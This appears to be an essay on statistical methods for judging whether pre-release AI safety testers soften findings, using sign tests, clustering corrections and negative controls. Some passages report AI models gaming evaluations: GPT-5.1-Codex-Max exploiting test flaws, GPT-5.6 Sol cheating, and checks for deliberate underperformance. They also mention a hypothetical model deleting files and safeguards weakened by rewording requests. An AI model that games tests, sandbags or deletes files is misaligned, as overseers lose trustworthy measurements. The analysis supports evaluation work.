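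A large gap with an innocent explanation distorts the sign test less than it distorts the average difference. Epoch AI measured an average of 55% on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the developer reported 65%. Epoch attributes the gap to different evaluation settings. Adding this pair to the other eight would raise the average difference from 0.7 to 1.7 points but lower the sign test's p-value only from 0.14 to 0.09.

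Investigators with several tests available may be tempted to run them all and publish only the one that gives the best result. Without Mistral, the sign test on Epoch's data gives a p-value of 0.06, but the Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests both give 2/128, or about 0.016. Dropping Mistral and reporting only the Wilcoxon test would therefore produce a "significant" finding that developers inflate their scores, whereas keeping Mistral and using the sign test would not, even though an investigator could defend every step of either analysis.

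The investigator should therefore name the main test in advance and use the others as checks. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) has a stricter rule for claims of small improvements in AI models. Researchers should claim an improvement only if a sign-flip test gives a p-value below 0.05 and the confidence interval lies entirely above zero. Anyone who accuses testers of bias should probably have to meet a similar standard.

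### Yes-or-no verdicts

Some findings have no score. A tester may simply conclude that a model does or does not cross a danger threshold. For pairs of such verdicts the usual method is McNemar's test. Suppose 20 models each have a pre-release and a post-release verdict:

| | Post-release: dangerous | Post-release: not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Pre-release: dangerous** | 3 | 1 |
| **Pre-release: not dangerous** | 7 | 9 |

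The testers agree about twelve models, and these pairs count as ties, so the sign test uses only the other eight. In seven of those, only the later tester found the model dangerous, so the earlier result favours the developer. Seven or more heads occur in nine of the 256 possible sequences of eight tosses, so the one-sided p-value is 9/256, or about 0.035, and the two-sided one is 0.07.

The p-value would be the same if the testers had agreed about 1,200 models instead of twelve, but the practical meaning would be very different. In the table, post-release testers call half the models dangerous and pre-release testers call a fifth dangerous, a gap of 30 percentage points. With 1,200 agreements, the gap would be half a point. Reports of McNemar's test and the sign test should therefore always give the number of agreements or ties.

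For large samples there is a quicker version of McNemar's test, which uses a bell curve to approximate the coin tosses. If b is the number of disagreements that flatter the developer and c the number that do not, the investigator calculates

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and compares it with 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Here z = 6 / √8 = 2.12.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions of the test in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. A test at the 5% level is supposed to raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. With 10 to 30 pairs, the exact version, which is based on coin tosses, did so less than 1% of the time on average. This caution also makes it miss many real differences. They recommend against it and prefer the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. In the example, this gives 1 + 8/2 = 5 ways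 instead of nine, and a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. The false-alarm rate of the two-sided mid-p test never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they examined, although this is not mathematically guaranteed.

The same adjustment works for the sign test, and would lower the p-value for Epoch's eight pairs from 0.14 to 0.09. Whether to use it depends on whether it is worse to miss a real effect or to report a false one. Fagerland and colleagues were writing for medical researchers, whose patients can die if a real effect is missed. Someone questioning the honesty of a few named organisations might accept the extra caution of the unadjusted test.

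### How many pairs are enough

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a lean that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. For the sign test at a one-sided 5% level, if q is the true share of divergences that flatter the developer, the number of pairs required is approximately

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q × (1 − q))) / (q − 0.5)]²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

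| True share of divergences that flatter | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 15 |
| 70% | about 37 |
| 60% | about 150 |

For small samples, the formula slightly understates the number of pairs needed, because a count can only be a whole number. With 15 pairs, eleven flattering ones give a p-value of 0.059, so the investigator needs twelve for a significant result. If the true share of flattering pairs is 80%, the chance of getting twelve or more is only 65%. An exact calculation shows that 18 pairs are needed to exceed 80% power.

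Epoch's eight pairs were far too few to detect a bias reliably. The result would have been significant only if at least seven of the eight had favoured the developer. If 70% of such differences favoured developers, that would happen only about a quarter of the time, and even at 80% it would happen only half the time. The p-value of 0.14 is therefore very weak evidence that developers report fairly, because such a result would be common whether or not they do.

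Tests that use sizes do better if the differences are well behaved. The previous section imagined pre-release results that look better by two points on average, with a standard deviation of four points. About 69% of divergences would then flatter the developer, and the sign test would need about 40 pairs. Miller's sample-size formula, adapted to one-sided tests, shows what a test of the average would need:

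n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / average lean)²

This comes to about 25 pairs. The saving shrinks or disappears if a few differences are far larger than the rest, which seems quite likely with AI tests.

Pairs are also scarce, and the matching rules exclude many of them. A realistic amount of data is enough to detect a strong lean, such as four in every five pairs favouring the developer, but probably not a 60% lean. An investigator who finds no lean with 20 pairs should say which leans the study could have detected.

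### Several pairs from one model

These calculations treat all pairs as independent, but pairs from the same model are not. Their early results may all come from one tester who had a rushed fortnight with one checkpoint, so if one pair favours the developer, the others probably will too.

A *correlation* measures how closely pairs from the same model go together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always point the same way. If every model supplies m pairs, then n pairs carry as much information as

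n / (1 + (m − 1) × correlation)

independent ones. Take forty pairs from eight models, five for each, with a correlation of 0.5. They are worth 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 13 independent pairs. That is fewer than the 15 needed to detect even an 80% lean.

Treating correlated pairs as independent leads to false alarms. With forty independent pairs, 26 flattering ones are enough for significance, and chance alone produces at least that many about 4% of the time. If the pairs come in correlated groups of five as above, this happens roughly 16% of the time. Miller found an even larger effect in a reading test called DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error, so the questions carried about as much information as a thousand independent ones.

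Testing the same models on more benchmarks adds little information. A hundred pairs from each of the eight models would give the investigator 800 pairs, but only about as much information as 16 independent pairs. Forty models with one pair each would provide 40 independent pairs. The investigator's time is usually better spent finding another model than finding another benchmark for a model already on the list.

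The sign-flip test needs only a small change to allow for grouping. Instead of flipping the sign of each pair separately, the investigator flips all the pairs from one model together. Suppose five models supply fifteen pairs:

| Model | Pairs | Flattering pairs | Sum of divergences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | +12 |
| B | 4 | 4 | +8 |
| C | 3 | 0 | −6 |
| D | 2 | 2 | +4 |
| E | 1 | 1 | +2 |

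Twelve of the fifteen pairs favour the developer, and a sign test that treated them as independent would give a p-value of 0.018. Flipping the signs of each model's pairs together gives only 2⁵ = 32 patterns for the five models. Five of these have a sum of at least the observed 20, so the p-value is 5/32, or about 0.16. Most of the apparent evidence in the sign test came from treating the nine pairs from models A and B as independent.

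*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare AI models on 136 tasks that require getting software running on servers. The tasks fall into 14 families with similar set-ups, so it flipped whole families, which gives 16,384 patterns. The two best models solved 75.0% and 72.8% of the tasks. The gap was at least as large as the real one in 9,728 patterns, a two-sided p-value of 0.59, so the test does not show that the leader is better. Only 24 patterns gave a gap at least as large as the one between the best model and the worst, which solved 52.9%.

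The number of models also limits how small the p-value can get. With four models there are 16 patterns, so the p-value cannot be below 1/16, whether each model supplies one pair or a hundred. Even with six or seven models, the possible p-values are few and far apart. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* handles this by fixing in advance how large an effect must be to count, and treating a coarse permutation test only as supporting evidence.

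According to *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019), flipping by group is reliable if there are many groups and none holds a large share of the data. If there are few groups, they must also be alike in certain ways. A study in which one famous model supplied half the pairs would meet neither condition. A cruder but safer option is to average the divergences for each model and run the ordinary sign test on the averages. In the example, the average is in the developer's favour for four of the five models, which gives a p-value of 6/32, or about 0.19.

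### Testers who appear in many pairs

Results can be grouped by tester as well as by model. A few organisations do most pre-release testing, and each has habits that affect all its results, such as a preferred harness or a cautious writing style. Epoch's data are an extreme case, because Epoch is the later tester in all eight pairs. If its settings elicit slightly weaker performance from every model than the developers' settings do, all eight differences shift in the developers' favour. Flipping signs by model would not reveal this, because the shift is in the same direction for every model.

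The investigator could instead flip signs by tester, so that all of AISI's pairs change sign together, all of METR's change together, and so on. This would properly test whether pre-release testers in general lean towards developers, but with four testers the p-value could never be below 1/16.

*A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering* (2021) offers a way to check whether a chosen grouping is too fine, for example whether results for different models from the same tester are still correlated. It warns against using the check to pick whichever grouping comes out better. The investigator should publish the check's result alongside the main one, whatever it shows. In this field, reporting p-values both by model and by tester seems the least bad option. If the result is significant by model but not by tester, the sample may show only that one or two testers that contributed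 many results err in developers' favour.

A *hierarchical model* can handle both groupings at once. The investigator assumes that each divergence is a sum of several parts:

divergence = overall lean + effect of the model + effect of the tester + noise

and then estimates the overall lean together with how much models and testers vary around it. *LearnLM* (2024), a study of AI tutors, used this approach because each expert had rated every system several times, and treating the ratings as independent would have made the researchers too certain.

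The estimates for individual models also become steadier through what statisticians call *partial pooling*, in which a model with little data borrows from the rest. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses this to get stable estimates from AI tests with different numbers of repetitions. Leaving tester effects aside, the weight on a model's own average is

weight = V / (V + N / m)

where V is the variance between models, N is the variance of the noise, m is the number of pairs for that model, and the overall lean gets the remaining weight. A within-model correlation of 0.5 means that V and N are equal. Suppose the overall lean is 2 points and one model shows an average divergence of 10. If that average comes from a single pair, the weight is one half and the estimate for the model is 6 points. If it comes from five pairs, the weight is 5/6 and the estimate is about 8.7.

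For a study of pre-release testing, this has two advantages over a p-value. It estimates the size of the lean with a range of uncertainty, and it lets the investigator add further terms, such as whether the measure concerns a dangerous or a marketable capability. It also requires more assumptions, usually including that differences among models and among testers follow a bell curve. Dozens of models provide enough data to correct a poor assumption about models, but four or five testers provide hardly enough to correct one about testers, so the estimated range for the overall lean may depend heavily on the investigator's starting assumptions. It is worth running the analysis with several different assumptions and publishing all the results.

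## Why more testing time produces the same pattern

A sign test can show that early results lean towards the developer, but not why. The main innocent explanation is that early testers have less time.

### How findings accumulate

Suppose a model does something alarming, such as deleting a user's files without permission, in 1% of long tasks. A tester who runs 50 tasks has about a 40% chance of seeing this at least once, because the chance of missing it every time is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. For a tester who runs 500 tasks, the chance of seeing it is more than 99%. If the model has 20 separate, equally rare faults, the tester with 50 tasks will find about eight on average, and the tester with 500 will find nearly all. Even if both testers honestly report what they find, the shorter list will make the developer look better.

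Known faults in a model accumulate as testing continues. Later testers can also read the early reports, copy the prompts that worked and use tools that others have built since. For example, METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview before its release in September 2024. After six days with the model, METR found that it did not outperform the best public model, but warned that it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. After the release, agent software such as AIDE substantially improved the model's performance at programming.

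Scores also rise if testers try several methods and report the best result, because trying another method can raise the best result but can't lower it. In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model. With METR's usual harness, the model had a *time horizon* of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. With OpenAI's Codex harness, the preliminary estimate was below one hour. A tester with time for only the Codex harness would have reported a much less capable model.

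The number of later testers also matters. If eleven equally skilled testers get results that differ only by luck, and one of them tested before release, an investigator who pairs the early result with the most alarming later one will find the later one more alarming ten times out of eleven. Pairing results by the closest settings, as recommended above, avoids this.

Rates are less affected by this problem than lists of faults or best scores. If a model deletes files in 1% of tasks, a tester should measure 1% on average whether they run 50 tasks or 500, though the larger sample gives a more precise figure. More effort raises the measured rate only if it changes the attempts themselves, for instance by letting the model work longer, or helps the tester notice incidents that a quick reading of the logs would miss.

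### A formula for the gap

For dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour, the difference within a pair has three parts:

gap = elicitation gain + softening + noise

As before, a positive gap means the early result looked better for the developer than the later one. The *elicitation gain* is how much worse for the developer the later result would be, purely because of more or better testing, if both testers reported exactly what they saw. *Softening* is how much better for the developer the early tester's reported result was than what the tester saw. *Noise* is chance variation, which averages zero.

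Suppose the elicitation gain is 5 points in every pair, nobody softens any results, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The gap is then positive unless noise lowers it by more than 5 points, or half a standard deviation, so about 69% of pairs are flattering. With 40 independent pairs, an investigator should expect about 28 flattering ones. The sign test needs 26 to be significant, so about three times in four the investigator would report a significant lean towards developers, although every tester had been candid.

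Collecting more pairs makes the mistake more likely. With 100 pairs, the test would reject the hypothesis of a fair coin about 99 times in 100. Those rejections would be correct, because the coin really is unfair, but it would be a mistake to interpret the unfairness as softening.

Other combinations give these results, again with noise of 10 points:

| Elicitation gain | Softening | Share of pairs that flatter the developer |
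|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 69% |
| 3 | 2 | 69% |
| 0 | 5 | 69% |
| 5 | 5 | 84% |
| −5 | 5 | 50% |

An investigator who sees 69% cannot tell whether the testers softened by five points, by two or not at all. The average size of the gap doesn't help, since it is five points in all three cases.

On a marketable capability, such as mathematics, the elicitation gain counts as negative, because extra effort raises a score that the developer wants to be high. This difference helps separate the two causes.

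The constant 5-point gain is only an illustration. The real gain depends on how much less the early tester could do and how strongly effort affects the test result.

### How long early testers have

The blogger miclchen collected published access periods in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model to help and checking some by hand. Most of the entries below come from that collection, which quotes the testers' and developers' reports.

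| Model | Release | Early tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
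| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The entry for o3 has two figures because OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks. Many other models had outside testers but no published testing period, so the periods in the table may not be typical.

Some developers reported longer testing periods. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers for the longest continuous period of pre-release access they had given an outside tester. Google DeepMind reported three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. Neither company named its testers, so outsiders cannot easily check these answers. OpenAI reported two to three weeks for GPT-5, which agrees with METR's account.

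The length of a window can also overstate the time that a tester had for useful work. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a diary of its two weeks:

- 4 November: METR received an early checkpoint.
- 7 November: it received another, and learned four days later that this was the final one.
- 12 November: OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
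- 14 November: METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR collected its main results after the warning, when it had two days left before the preliminary report and about six before the two weeks ended. It could not run its alternative harnesses on exactly the same tasks as the main test. It also looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, some of them from the early checkpoint. It hoped to examine the reasoning in all its main tests in future.

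SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran automated tests, and three biologists spent about 22 hours talking to the models. The biologists found that rewording a request could sometimes weaken a refusal, but they did not systematically try to defeat the safeguards, and SecureBio said it was uncertain whether a highly motivated user could. If someone found a reliable way round the safeguards after release, the earlier result would look too favourable to OpenAI by comparison. That would not mean SecureBio had softened its findings, because it had stated plainly what it had not tested.

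By July 2026, some testers were telling Axios that they had far less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks. The table does not show a steady decline, since METR had GPT-4.5 for only a week in early 2025 and GPT-5 for three weeks that summer. But the table ends in April 2026, before the complaints appeared, and AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 are consistent with them.

The testers also complained about rate limits, which cap how fast they can use a model. Researchers often share a single access point with other testers and quickly reach its cap. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking puzzles, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could use 17.75 billion tokens. If a shared access point allowed a tester one million tokens a minute, this could take more than twelve days. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and a hacking tester with the same amount of time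 and that limit would have to make fewer attempts or use fewer tokens in each.

An evaluator with a short testing window can still use a large token budget. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, partly because its harness used more tokens per action with this model. Tokens beyond the first 5 million made only a modest difference. The short window probably limited METR's computing less than its human work, such as adapting a harness, repairing broken tasks and reading transcripts.

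### How much extra effort changes a score

The best measurements of what extra computing can do come from the AISI study of token budgets that supplied some of the matching rules above. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When an attempt grew too long for the model's working memory, it summarised the earlier part and continued.

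A model could submit answers repeatedly within a run. In half the runs it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the software had saved the answer. The researchers then compared performance at the usual published budget and at their own larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
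|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

If the elicitation gain on a hacking test were 12 points and the noise were 10 points, about 88% of pairs would favour the developer. With a gain of 0.3 points, 51% would, and an investigator would need thousands of pairs to distinguish that from an even split. An estimate of the gain from one benchmark can therefore be badly wrong for another.

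The two large gains are uncertain. The researchers report margins of ±11.0 points for the FrontierMath average and ±10.4 for the Humanity's Last Exam average. They used only twelve FrontierMath tasks, so each task is worth 8.3 points and the gain is about one and a half tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were correct and 8.3 when they did not. The smaller figure is more relevant to a user who has no answer key.

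Testing effort can still affect scores on benchmarks where the gains were small. Published budgets for SWE-Bench Pro range from about 0.5 million to 16 million tokens, and the 0.3 points are the gain beyond the top of that range. A tester who used a budget near the bottom might have missed considerably more. Compared with the first submission alone, repeated submissions raised performance by 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 14.2 on HealthBench, the two benchmarks where more tokens added almost nothing.

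Part of this improvement comes from the scoring rule. The study gives a run credit from the first correct answer onwards, even if the model later changes its mind, so measured performance cannot fall. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, scores on most benchmarks were lower. HealthBench scores fell most, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A tester who records whether a model ever succeeded will see a larger gain from extra attempts than one who grades its final answer.

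None of the five benchmarks in the table measures a dangerous capability directly, but the study also includes earlier data from two hacking tests. In one, a set of 71 puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. In the other, a simulated company network called The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. A later tester with more computing power could therefore well find a model more dangerous at hacking than earlier tests showed.

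The difference may grow with newer models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets, while later models generally kept improving with larger ones. Testers who keep the same budget year after year could miss a growing share of what models can do. McFadyen and colleagues describe the gains they measured as a conservative lower bound, since they used one simple harness and did not tailor it to each benchmark.

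However, these studies compared small budgets with large ones, not early testers with late ones. If an early tester already uses a large budget, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, most of this gain disappears.

Other kinds of effort can matter even more. Meta tested one of its models for hacking ability with very poor elicitation, and when other researchers repeated the work more carefully, the model's success rate on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, then at about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts.

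In a third case, Anthropic measured 0.21 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. METR had previously measured 0.51. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable, but the 0.30 difference is ten times the 0.03 by which Anthropic's next model improved on this one.

Critics of company testing picked these extreme examples because the elicitation was poor. The examples also involve developers testing their own models, and a developer has reasons to be content with a low score on a dangerous capability. They show how large an elicitation gain can be, but not how large it usually is between two outside testers. In the RE-Bench case, the higher score came first, so METR's advantage was presumably skill or method rather than more time with the model after its release.

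### When the early tester has the advantage

Early testers sometimes have better access than customers get later. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex harness, according to METR (2026). For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not independently verify this, but if it was true, METR started with knowledge that later testers would have had to discover themselves.

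Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had switched off safety filters for early testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro and given them higher usage limits than its customers. OpenAI and xAI reported giving some testers versions without the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Testers may find a dangerous ability in such a version that they would miss with an ordinary account. The elicitation gain in the formula is then negative, because the early tester had a better chance of finding the problem.

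SecureBio had little time to test GPT-5.5 and unusually open access to it, with OpenAI switching off the model's biological content filters for the whole test. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4, but the GPT-5.4 figure included the effect of the filters, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how the released GPT-5.5 would behave. Anyone comparing SecureBio's result with one from an ordinary GPT-5.5 account would face the same problem.

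Even with the filters off, SecureBio could not fully test GPT-5.5's abilities, because the model itself still refused some tasks. It partly or completely refused 23% of attempts at a task about evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. It also refused so many protein-design tasks that SecureBio had little data to judge its skill. Sometimes it refused and then supplied part of the solution anyway, so the score depends on whether the tester counts such a reply as a refusal.

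Having less time can also make a model look more dangerous, because careful checking sometimes lowers a score. METR used an AI monitor to check 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's attempts, and it flagged 27 as possible cheating. Staff read those and confirmed that in 14 the model had exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Counting the 14 as failures reduced the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. A hurried tester who missed them would have published the higher estimate of a dangerous capability, to OpenAI's disadvantage, but also a cheating rate of zero instead of about 4%, to its advantage.

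The treatment of cheating affected the result far more for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are left out, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. A later tester who scored the cheating differently could get a vastly different estimate, even if both testers worked equally hard and were equally honest.

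Post-release testers also vary widely in skill and resources. A specialist institute may spend months on a released model, whereas many academic researchers use an old model with simple prompts. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming and other fields. For each paper they could score, they compared the most capable model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

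The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers published in the first quarter of 2026.

Most papers do not say when the tests were run, so the audit usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. In the 746 usable papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. These papers may be better than average in other ways too, but the difference suggests 10.45 is a rough figure. The gap was in the same direction under every assumption about dates that the researchers tried.

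Using an old model does not by itself bias a pair of results, because both concern the same model. A 2026 paper on GPT-4o could be matched with a test from before GPT-4o's release, though it would add nothing about newer models. Weak elicitation is a bigger problem, because a researcher who asks a model each question once, without tools or extended reasoning, may get a lower score than a pre-release specialist did two years earlier. If the test measures a dangerous capability, the lower score would make the later result look better for the developer.

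Gringras and Salahshoor could not measure how often this happens, because they did not rerun any tests and most papers omit the necessary details. Among papers on models with optional reasoning whose full text they could read, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on. Only 5.6% of the papers on models that can use tools stated whether the model had access to any. Some of the others may have used good settings without mentioning them. 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied, so a strict matching rule would exclude nearly all of this literature from the main count.

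A looser rule would admit more of these papers, whose elicitation is weak. If weak elicitation lowered academic testers' scores for dangerous capabilities by 5 points, and pre-release specialists had understated theirs by 5 points, the two effects would cancel. Half the pairs would favour the developer, and the sign test would not detect the bias.

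## Separating softening from unequal testing effort

An investigator who finds that tests favour developers needs comparisons in which softening and unequal testing effort would produce different results. Five designs can provide such comparisons, and a sixth check needs only a single report. This section uses an invented data set to illustrate the problem and try out two of the designs.

### Forty invented pairs

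The numbers in this data set are invented. Each of the 40 models has one pair, and 28 of the pairs favour the developer. If favourable and unfavourable pairs were equally likely, the probability of 28 or more favourable pairs would be about 0.008, which looks like strong evidence against the testers.

But in the earlier example, with an elicitation gain of 5 points and noise of 10, candid testers produced flattering pairs 69% of the time. The sign test works just as well with a baseline of 69% as with one of 50%. If q is the share of flattering pairs that unequal effort alone would produce, the p-value is the sum of C(40, j) × qʲ × (1 − q)⁴⁰⁻ʲ over j from 28 to 40.

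| Share expected from unequal effort alone | p-value for 28 of 40 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.008 |
| 55% | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.13 |
| 69% | 0.52 |

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the choice of benchmark, so the investigator has to justify that choice. A p-value of 0.52 does not rule out softening, because a smaller elicitation gain plus some softening would give the same 28 pairs.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes a method medical researchers use to find such a benchmark. They collect many comparisons in which the treatment cannot have had an effect, and use the differences that still appear as an "empirical null distribution". The researchers who introduced the method used 37 such comparisons in one study and 67 in another.

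For AI tests, the equivalent would be pairs of testers who both used ordinary accounts, one with little time and the other with months. Neither has private access to lose, so any difference in their results should mostly reflect effort. If 40 such pairs also split 28 to 12, the best estimate of the benchmark would be 70%, but the true share could plausibly be from 55% to 82%. If it were 55%, the 28 flattering pairs in the main data set would still look suspicious.

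### Repeating the early test

The most direct design is to rerun the pre-release test after release with the same harness, tasks and token budget. Suppose a pre-release tester reported that a model succeeded in 40% of hacking attempts, and a later tester with ten times the tokens reported 55%. If a rerun at the original budget gives 42%, then 13 of the 15 points appeared only with the larger budget, leaving two for softening or chance to explain. If the rerun gives 53%, the larger budget explains only two points, and the other 13 need another explanation. METR's repeated measurements, discussed later, come fairly close to this design.

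The rerun must use the same total number of tokens as the early tester and divide them among attempts in the same way. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt at each task with ten shorter ones that shared the same budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. With ten attempts, the success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath.

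Letting models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam raised their scores by 25.2 points when the software told them whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it did not. A rerun that changed the feedback setting could therefore create a larger gap than softening plausibly would.

Random variation also makes softening hard to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting five points of softening in a score near 40%, the original test and the rerun would each need about 1,200 independent attempts. Tests on simulated networks often have ten. A single rerun can therefore reveal a badly wrong figure, but detecting a slight bias in the developer's favour would require reruns on many models.

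It is also hard to find the right person to do the rerun. An outsider may lack the original checkpoint, the unpublished tasks or the version without safeguards. The original tester may have all of these, but still wants access to the developer's next model.

Even a perfect rerun would not reveal that a tester had chosen a lenient protocol. If the tester set a low token limit to please the developer, a rerun with the same limit would produce the same low score. It also would not show whether the tester described the score fairly.

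### Benchmarks that barely respond to effort

A *negative control* is a comparison in which one suspected cause cannot operate, so any remaining difference must come from another. Benchmarks whose scores hardly change with extra tokens, such as SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench in the AISI study of token budgets, could serve as negative controls. If unequal budgets explain the whole lean in the developer's favour, it should disappear on these benchmarks and remain on those where extra tokens do change scores. If testers soften their results everywhere, the lean should appear on both kinds.

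Suppose ten of the 40 invented pairs come from benchmarks of this kind:

| Benchmark | Pairs | Flattering pairs | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to extra effort | 30 | 23 | +7.0 |
| Barely responds | 10 | 5 | 0.0 |

Unequal effort would produce this pattern, but ten controls are too few to rule out softening. Even if testers had softened every result by five points, the investigator would have about a one in six chance of seeing five or fewer flattering controls. With noise of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average control gap is about −7 to +7. The investigator also can't be sure that the two kinds of benchmark differ, since chance alone would put so few of the 28 flattering pairs among the controls about 12% of the time. The investigator would need about 25 controls to have a good chance of detecting five points of softening.

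More controls would not remove every doubt. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that opposing biases can cancel and that no finite amount of data can prove that an association is absent. Bias may also be small in the control but large in the comparison that matters.

Bots and colleagues write that a control can detect bias in a medical study only if the treatment has no effect on it and the biases in the main comparison affect it in the same way. Here the aim is instead to remove the effect of effort and leave softening in place, so the control must be insensitive to effort but as easy to soften as the results under suspicion.

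HealthBench does not fully meet the first requirement. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed token budget among ten attempts instead of using it all on one, the HealthBench success rate rose from 0.50 to 0.78. Repeated submissions also raised scores on HealthBench, as they did on SWE-Bench Pro. HealthBench is therefore a reasonable control for a larger token budget but a poor one for more attempts.

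The second requirement may be harder to meet, as a medical example shows. In *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (Núñez and Matthews, 2025), some patients stop taking a drug that raises potassium in the blood, while others continue. Those who continue get more blood tests, so their doctors may find more cases of high potassium even if it is equally common in both groups.

The original study used broken bones as a negative control. But people usually notice a broken bone without a blood test, so two groups could have equal numbers of fractures even if one was tested more often. Núñez and Matthews suggest using another laboratory measurement, such as cholesterol, because doctors would probably order it for the same patients.

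A programming benchmark that software scores has the same weakness as the broken bones. Automatic scoring leaves little room for leniency, whereas someone assessing a hacking attempt may have to decide whether a partial success counts. So equal programming scores before and after release would not show that the tester judged the hacking fairly.

A better control would be a danger test that takes little effort to run but still needs human judgment. A fixed list of plainly worded harmful requests might come close, because each request takes only one reply and a tester still has to judge replies in which the model refuses and then supplies half the answer.

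### Dangerous and marketable capabilities

Too little effort lowers scores on both dangerous and marketable capabilities, which flatters the developer only on the dangerous ones. A tester who softens everything, by contrast, would report too little hacking ability and too much mathematical ability, and both errors would flatter the developer. The investigator can therefore compare the two kinds of gap, ideally for the same model and the same two testers:

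dangerous gap = elicitation gain + softening

marketable gap = −elicitation gain + softening

Suppose the dangerous gap is +7 points and the marketable gap is −3. If the elicitation gain and the softening are each the same size for both capabilities, adding the two equations gives 4 = 2 × softening, so the softening is 2 points and the elicitation gain is 5.

However, a safety tester may have no reason to inflate a mathematics score. The developer already publishes its own, and is unlikely to withdraw access over a lower score in an outside safety report. If the tester softens only the hacking result, the marketable gap implies an elicitation gain of 3 points, which leaves 4 points of softening.

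The calculation also fails if extra effort helps more with one capability than with the other. An elicitation gain of 7 points on hacking and 3 on mathematics would explain both gaps without any softening. Such a difference is possible, because the effect of token budgets varies widely between benchmarks.

The directions of the gaps are more reliable than their sizes. If many early results favour developers on both kinds of capability, too little effort by the early testers cannot explain the pattern. If the early results favour developers only on dangerous capabilities, the testers may have been short of time or may have softened only the findings that worried the developer. The comparison can therefore provide evidence of softening but can't rule it out.

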